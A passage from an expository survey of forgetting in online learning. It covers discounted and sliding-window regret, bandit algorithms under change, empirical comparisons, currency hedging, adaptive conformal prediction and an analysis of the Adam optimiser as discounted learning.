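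Kapralov and Panigrahy had already stated a result of this kind for experts, but the 2025 paper describes their proof as a sketch with gaps and inaccuracies. Their theorem also excludes short windows. With ten experts and a million rounds, it applies only to windows of about 2600 rounds or more.

The grid of sleeping copies gives the same order for every α between 0 and 1, so it covers more than the merging method. It also applies to losses with more curvature, such as exp-concave losses, for which Yang and colleagues obtain discounted regret of order ln T × (1 + ln(1/(1 − α))) with about log T copies. *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* considers combining the two ideas, with a copy for every pair of a starting round and a discount factor. This would take on the order of T log T copies, but the grid of intervals reduces the number to log² T.

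### Two queries a round

The results so far assume that the learner sees every expert's loss. If the learner sees only the loss of the expert it follows, no algorithm can guarantee low regret on every interval. Daniely and colleagues prove that for any ε > 0, no algorithm can guarantee regret of order τ^(1−ε) on every interval, where τ is the interval's length, even with only two experts and a bound that allows extra factors of log T.

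Suppose A always loses ½ and B always loses 1. Each look at B adds half a point to the learner's regret, so a learner with regret of at most 100 over 10,000 rounds looks at B at most 200 times on average. Divide the game into 400 blocks of 25 rounds. In at least one block, the learner averages at most half a look at B, so it has at least a ½ chance of not looking at all. If the adversary makes B perfect in that block, the learner still has at least a ½ chance of missing the change, and its expected regret there is at least a quarter of the block's length. A learner with lower regret over the whole game must look at B less often, which leaves longer blocks unobserved.

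A second query each round avoids this conflict. The learner follows one expert and observes another, so exploring doesn't add to its loss. Earlier interval algorithms needed about log T queries a round, one for each awake copy. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Adaptive Regret for Bandits Made Possible* that two are enough, with all the copies and the master updating from the same second query.

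The learner divides an observed loss by the probability of observing it, so how it chooses which expert to observe affects its regret. Observing each expert equally often would make regret about √K times too large. Lu and colleagues instead mix two distributions, one that follows the copies' average choice and one that favours experts to which at least one copy gives a high probability.

Their algorithm still keeps weights for all K experts. In *Online Learning with Limited Information in the Sliding Window Model*, Braverman, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduced the memory to a power of log T, with regret of the same order apart from logarithmic factors.

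| Method | Regret on τ rounds | Queries per round | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and colleagues, with bandit learners as copies | √(Kτ log T) | about log T | at least K |
| Lu and colleagues | √(Kτ log K) × (log T)^1.5 | 2 | at least K |
| Braverman and colleagues | √(Kτ) × a power of log T | 2 | a power of log T |

The low-memory algorithm keeps a pool of experts and adds a few at random at regular intervals. It keeps the pool small by removing any expert whose record is not clearly better than the record from following the best other member in each period. The best expert may be missing from the pool, but only for a limited number of periods, and the algorithm handles those periods by running further versions of itself on shorter timescales. It chooses the second query without regard to its past results, so that the versions don't affect each other's estimates. The grid of intervals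 then extends the guarantee to every interval.

Standard methods for computing statistics over a sliding window don't work here. They typically keep a few running summaries that start at different times, which is enough to estimate a total to within a constant factor. If the learner's loss over W rounds is proportional to W, a constant-factor error is also proportional to W, which is much larger than the target regret of order √W.

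Braverman and colleagues also state that regret must be near-linear with one query, even for windows of a single length W. The lower bound they cite rules out only learners that handle all interval lengths at once, so it does not show this. For one known W, Exp3 with a fixed-share step avoids near-linear regret. Combining the two regret proofs, with a share of 1/W, gives expected regret of at most about √(2KW(ln(KW) + 1)) on every window of W rounds.

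The new algorithm's guarantee is informative only for very large problems. With 1000 experts and a window of a million rounds, √(KW) is about 32,000, or 3% of the window. Two extra factors of ln T would be enough to raise this above a million, the length of the window. The guarantee also assumes that the adversary fixes all the losses in advance.

A learner with low regret over every window may still use old data. The longest intervals on the grid can cover half the game or more, and the copies that run on them use losses from long before the last W rounds. Such a learner may therefore not comply with data-retention rules, which Braverman and colleagues cite as one reason to study sliding windows.

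## How does forgetting perform in practice?

In tests, learners that forget usually do better than learners that use the full history when the best expert changes, and often do worse when it doesn't. Discounts and windows tend to perform about equally on the same data. Most of these tests set the timescale using information that is unavailable in advance, such as the number of changes, so their results are closer to the best case than to ordinary use.

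### Bandits that forget

Several direct comparisons of discounts and windows come from the bandit problem, where the learner sees only the reward of the expert it follows. When rewards are random, a standard method is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. It scores each expert by its average reward so far plus a bonus of √(ξ ln t/n), where t is the round, n is the number of times the learner has followed that expert, and ξ is a constant. The learner follows the expert with the highest score, so it occasionally tries experts it has rarely followed.

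*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) analyses two versions of UCB that forget old data. Discounted UCB, which Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed in 2006, multiplies the past rewards and the count n by α in every round. Sliding-window UCB uses only the last M rounds. In both versions, an expert's n shrinks while the learner isn't choosing it, so its bonus grows until the learner tries it again.

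These repeated trials increase regret on steady data, but a learner that makes too few of them can miss a change. Ordinary UCB tries an inferior expert only about log T times in T rounds. If that expert then becomes the best for a while, UCB may not detect the change. Garivier and Moulines measure regret against the expert with the highest average reward in each round. They prove that a rule whose regret is only of order log T on steady data must have regret of order T/log T or more on some problem with changes. No rule can keep its regret below order √T on both steady and changing data.

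Suppose the experts' average rewards change at S unknown times and stay constant in between. The expected number of times that sliding-window UCB follows any one inferior expert is then at most about

C(T/M) ln M + SM,

where C grows as 1/gap², and the gap is the smallest difference between that expert's average and the best one's. The first term comes from trying the expert again in each window, and the second from the delay after each change. The best M is proportional to √(T ln T/S), which gives regret of order √(ST ln T). The best discount factor gives √(ST) ln T, which is slightly larger. Both choices require the learner to know T and S.

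### Why rare changes make a window safe

After a change, a window holds outdated rewards for at most M rounds. The estimates are then unbiased, because every reward in the window comes from the current averages. Bias from each change can therefore affect choices for at most about M rounds.

In Schneider and Vodrahalli's counterexample, the window almost never holds data from a single phase. The pattern changes four times in every 3M rounds, so the SM term in the bandit theorem's bound comes to 4M for every 3M rounds played. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees nothing because its bound exceeds the number of rounds.

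Randomness therefore matters less than which side chooses first. In the bandit analysis, the number of changes is fixed first, and the designer then picks a window that is short compared with the typical time between changes. In the counterexample, the designer picks the window first, and the adversary then spaces the changes based on that window.

A similar reversal weakens the bandit guarantee itself. Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, let the adversary choose the gap between the experts after seeing the window. With at most one change in the whole game, the worst-case regret of sliding-window UCB is still at least

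(1/20) × (K ln T)^(1/3) × T^(2/3),

or T/20 if that is smaller, whatever the window.

The proof uses two problems. In the first, nothing changes, but the gap is of order √(K ln M/M), which is too small to detect from M rounds of data. The learner keeps following inferior experts, and a longer window would help. In the second, one change occurs after a history that left the experts nearly level, and the learner stays with the wrong expert until the old data leave the window, so a shorter window would help. Garivier and Moulines's √T bound is consistent with this result because it holds for a fixed gap and becomes very large as the gap shrinks.

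Exp3 with a fixed-share step has regret of order √(KT ln(KT)) on all problems with one change, so the window is not the best method for them. But the constants in the bounds differ so much that the lower bound for the window exceeds the upper bound for Exp3 with sharing only in games of a trillion rounds or more.

Discounting appears to have the same limits. For rewards such as clicks on advertisements, Russac, Faury and colleagues (2021) prove the same guarantees for a discounted and a windowed method in *Self-Concordant Analysis of Generalized Linear Bandits with Forgetting*. They bound regret at order √T if the gap has a known minimum and T^(2/3) otherwise, ignoring logarithmic factors.

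Keeping the full history is much worse. Mendelson and Tadmor also consider a rule that explores at random with probability ε and otherwise follows the expert with the best average. This rule can lose at least T/8 after a single change, whatever ε is.

### Simulations with known changes

Garivier and Moulines simulated 10,000 rounds with three experts, each giving a reward of either 1 or 0. The experts' probabilities of giving a 1 were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, except that the third expert's was 0.9 between rounds 3000 and 5000. They tuned each method to the length of the game and the number of changes. This gave a discount factor of 0.9975, which has an effective window of 400 rounds, and a sliding window of about 1214 rounds.

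The discounted and windowed rules performed almost equally well, and both found the best expert after each change much sooner than ordinary UCB or Exp3 with sharing. Ordinary UCB did best at first, and it reacted quickly when the third expert improved because it had tried that expert so rarely that the bonus was still large. It was very slow to switch away when the expert got worse again, because by then it had collected roughly 2000 rewards averaging 0.9. It would have needed about 8000 more averaging 0.4 to bring the average down to 0.5, but only 5000 rounds remained.

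In a second simulation, one expert's probability of yielding a reward rose and fell smoothly around 0.5, while the other's stayed at 0.5. The two forgetting rules again performed about equally well, and both did better than the other two methods.

The theorem does not explain these results. With the settings of the first simulation, its upper bound on trials of the 0.4 expert is about 1420 per window, but each window has only 1214 rounds, so the bound rules nothing out.

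Russac, Vernade and Cappé (2019) compared more methods in *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments*, running each one 100 times. Their learner predicts rewards by linear regression on the features of each option, and the regression coefficients change over time. The baselines were a full-history learner, a method that tries to detect changes, and an "oracle" that restarts exactly when a change occurs. They set both the window and the effective window using a formula based on the total amount of change, which a real learner would not know. In the simulation with sudden changes, this formula gives about 170 rounds for each.

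That simulation had 6000 rounds, with changes after rounds 1000, 2000 and 3000. The discounted and windowed learners adapted to the changes with some delay, while the full-history learner had high regret for long periods after the last change. The oracle did best. The detector found the first change in 95% of runs, the second in none and the third in 6%, although it did better with less noise. When the coefficients instead drifted slowly for 3000 rounds, the detector found nothing, and both forgetting methods again performed similarly.

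A third simulation used 50 features from the advertising company Criteo's traffic data. Russac and colleagues estimated the coefficients from real clicks, generated artificial rewards from them, and reversed the sign of 60% of the coefficients at round 4000. The full-history learner did better than the forgetting learners before the change but much worse afterwards.

### A comparison that favours the window

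In *An Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Mechanisms for UCB-based Algorithms*, Chen (2025) instead concludes that discounting fails and windows work. The experts were nine groups of users in the MovieLens data set and 80 fashion items in the Open Bandit Dataset. Each reward was a random draw from the real ratings or clicks. In some tests, the two best and two worst experts swapped rewards, either suddenly at four points or gradually in two periods. The table shows average regret after 100,000 rounds.

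| Data | Changes | Full history | Discount | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | none | 4718 | 5289 | 1525 |
| MovieLens | sudden | 5763 | 6377 | 4299 |
| MovieLens | gradual | 5612 | 6126 | 2473 |
| Open Bandit | none | 2175 | 2183 | 2157 |
| Open Bandit | sudden | 2180 | 2189 | 1772 |
| Open Bandit | gradual | 2177 | 2185 | 1970 |

On the MovieLens data, the window's advantage over the full history is largest when nothing changes, even though forgetting has no benefit in that case. The advantage probably comes from how much the methods explore. Chen's window keeps a separate list of recent rewards for each expert, so an expert's record stays the same while the learner isn't choosing it. The discounted rule shrinks every expert's record in every round, which forces the learner to keep trying bad experts. The test therefore compares two exploration rules as well as two ways of forgetting.

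The design has other weaknesses. Chen averaged only three runs and did not state the discount factor or search for a good one. Chen also set the window from the known number of changes, and acknowledges that this gave the window an advantage.

Chen also tested a rule that computes both a discounted and a windowed score for each expert and uses the higher one. On MovieLens with sudden changes, its regret was 2511, well below the window's 4299. With gradual changes, its regret was 3187, above the window's 2473. On the Open Bandit data, it did worse than the window in every test. Clicks in that data are so rare that the experts are hard to tell apart.

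### Discounting in currency hedging

Discounted exponential weights has been field-tested in currency trading. A market maker is a firm that buys from and sells to its clients and is left holding whatever they have sold to it. It can hedge by making trades that offset part of this position, which limits its losses but can also reduce its profits.

Al-baghdadi, Kalnishkan and colleagues (2022), in *Online Portfolio Hedging with the Weak Aggregating Algorithm*, used 41 months of hourly data from a real market maker for three currency pairs. For each pair, the experts were 100 hedging rules with different settings, each giving a fraction of the position to hedge. The learner hedges the average of these fractions, weighted by discounted exponential weights.

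The main measure was the Calmar ratio, which is the total profit divided by its largest fall from an earlier peak. The table shows this ratio for a loss function that counts the hedge's losses but not its gains. A discount of 10% an hour means α = 0.9, which gives an effective window of ten hours.

| Currency pair | No hedging | No discount | 2.5% an hour | 10% an hour | 20% an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
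| Euro/dollar | 1.22 | 0.85 | 2.57 | 3.63 | 2.81 |
| Pound/dollar | −0.01 | 1.78 | 2.86 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Euro/pound | 2.11 | 2.87 | 2.87 | 2.15 | 2.10 |

Discounting by 10% an hour more than quadrupled the ratio for euro/dollar but reduced it to less than a third for pound/dollar. The results also depend on the loss function. Al-baghdadi and colleagues tried five versions that weight gains and losses differently. A 2.5% discount raised the ratio under all five for euro/dollar, two for pound/dollar and none for euro/pound.

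Their explanation is that euro/dollar had no lasting trend after the first months, so no hedging rule stayed best for long. Pound/dollar had long trends, so the same rules did well for long periods. This explanation agrees with the theory, but they arrived at it after seeing the results, and three currency pairs are too few to test it.

They also compared the discounts on the full record. A trader in 2014 would not have known that 10% an hour would suit one pair and 2.5% another. The test did not include a sliding window or a method for choosing the discount as the data arrived. The worst-case guarantee is weak at such short timescales. With 100 experts and α = 0.9, it allows discounted regret of up to 4.8 times the largest hourly difference between experts, and the maximum possible is 10 times that difference.

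### Prediction intervals under drift

Forgetting also matters when estimating a forecast's uncertainty. Conformal prediction builds an interval around a forecast from the sizes of past errors. If 90% of past temperature errors were below 3 degrees, the 90% interval is the forecast plus or minus 3 degrees. When conditions drift, past errors become a poor guide to future ones, and the interval may miss far more than 10% of outcomes.

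Gibbs and Candès proposed a correction in 2021, called adaptive conformal inference. The forecaster aims for a miss rate of 10% but builds each interval as if the target were a, and adjusts a after every outcome:

new a = a + γ(0.1 − miss),

where miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers a, which widens the next interval. With γ = 0.005, a miss lowers a by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

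Adding up the updates shows that the number of misses differs from 10% of the rounds by the total change in a, divided by γ. Since a stays between −γ and 1 + γ, the difference is at most 181 misses if a starts at 0.1. After 10,000 rounds, the miss rate is therefore within 1.81 percentage points of the target on any data. However, a forecaster could also meet the target with useless intervals, by giving an infinitely wide interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time.

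With a large step size γ, the intervals adapt quickly to a change, but their width becomes erratic. In a later version, Gibbs and Candès run several step sizes side by side as experts and combine them using exponential weights with a small fixed share, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose one in advance.

### The Adam optimiser as discounted learning

Neural network training also uses discounting. Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce a loss. Each step uses a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in 2014, is one of the most widely used methods for turning gradients into steps.

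Ahn, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Optimizer via Online Learning of Updates*, show that Adam is a discounted form of follow the regularised leader. They build on an idea of Cutkosky and colleagues from 2023, in which an online learner chooses the steps instead of the parameter values. If the learner changes a parameter by x and the gradient turns out to be g, its loss is gx. The derivation for one parameter is short:

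1. With a quadratic penalty x²/(2η), the regularised leader is −η times the sum of the past gradients.
2. To discount old gradients, the learner multiplies the gradient from step s by β^(−s), so that newer ones count more.
3. It sets η to a constant c divided by the square root of the sum of the squares of these rescaled gradients.

The common factors cancel, and the step is

x = −c × (discounted sum of gradients) / √(discounted sum of squared gradients),

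where a gradient from s steps ago has weight β^s in the first sum and β^(2s) in the second.

Suppose β is 0.9. If the gradient is always 1, the step settles at −4.36c. If the gradient alternates between 1 and −1, the step's size is only about 0.23c. The learner therefore takes much larger steps when the gradients agree. Multiplying all gradients by ten doesn't change the step, much as AdaHedge's weights don't depend on the scale of the losses. If the gradient has been 1 for a long time and then switches to −1, the step changes direction after seven of the new gradients.

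Ahn and colleagues explain why Adam both adds up past gradients and discounts them. They construct a problem with two parameters in which the best step changes only slightly in total. A learner that uses only the latest gradient has regret of at least T − 3 against the best steps, and one that adds up all past gradients without discounting has regret of at least (T − 3)/2. With a suitable discount, regret is of order T^(2/3). Lower regret in choosing steps gives a better guarantee for the training loss.

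The paper also includes a small experiment with 100 parameters, in which each step gave a gradient for only one of them, chosen at random. Plain gradient descent was slow because most parameters had no new gradient at any given step. Adam without discounting did badly once parameters passed their best values, because old gradients kept pushing them the same way. Adam with discounting did best. The experiment imitates the theoretical example, so it illustrates the argument but does not show that the argument explains why Adam works on large networks.

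The same approach covers Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each matrix of parameters as a unit. *Muon with Finite Newton-Schulz* (2026) notes that, if computed exactly, Muon is follow-the-leader on discounted losses with a limit on the size of each step.

### What the theory of Adam leaves out

Adam has two discount factors, β₁ for the gradients and β₂ for their squares. Ahn and colleagues' main results cover only β₂ = β₁², so β₁ = 0.9 would require β₂ = 0.81. But Kingma and Ba's default is β₂ = 0.999, and developers of large language models often use 0.95. The best discount in the analysis also depends on the length of training. For a million steps, it gives an effective window on the order of 10,000 steps, whereas β₁ = 0.9 gives a window of ten.

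*How to Set β₁, β₂ in Adam* (Nguyen, 2025) extends the regret bound to other pairs of values. When β₂ is at least β₁², the main term is proportional to the square root of the sum of squared gradients, discounted by β₂. If all gradients have size 1, this square root is 2.3 for β₂ = 0.81, 4.5 for 0.95 and 31.6 for 0.999. With β₁ = 0.9 and the default β₂, the full bound is larger than the largest possible discounted regret, so it can't explain why the default works.

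For gradients fixed in advance, β₂ = β₁² gives the best bound. But Nguyen constructs a case where the gradients depend on the learner's earlier steps and a larger β₂ does better. Gradients in real training also depend on earlier steps, so the theory doesn't settle which values to use. The experimental evidence is no clearer, since Nguyen cites Orvieto and Gower's extensive 2025 experiments as showing that β₂ = β₁² is often best, while a 2026 paper cites the same experiments in favour of β₁ = β₂.

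*Adam Converges in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Liu, 2026) proves the first convergence rate for the original Adam algorithm on losses that are neither convex nor smooth, a class that includes the losses of many neural networks. Earlier analyses of this type left out Adam's bias correction, which divides each discounted sum by the total weight so far so that the first steps are not distorted. One of these, by Xie and colleagues, allows a range of values for β₁ and β₂. Many of the earlier analyses also added operations that Adam doesn't have, such as capping large steps.

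Liu's bound on how far the learner is from a point where nearby gradients average out to zero shrinks slowly with the number of steps T, as 1/T^(2/13), so halving it takes about 90 times as many steps. The proof also multiplies the learning rate by a fresh random number at every step, which programmers don't do in practice. Liu does not know how to prove a convergence rate for a non-random learning rate.
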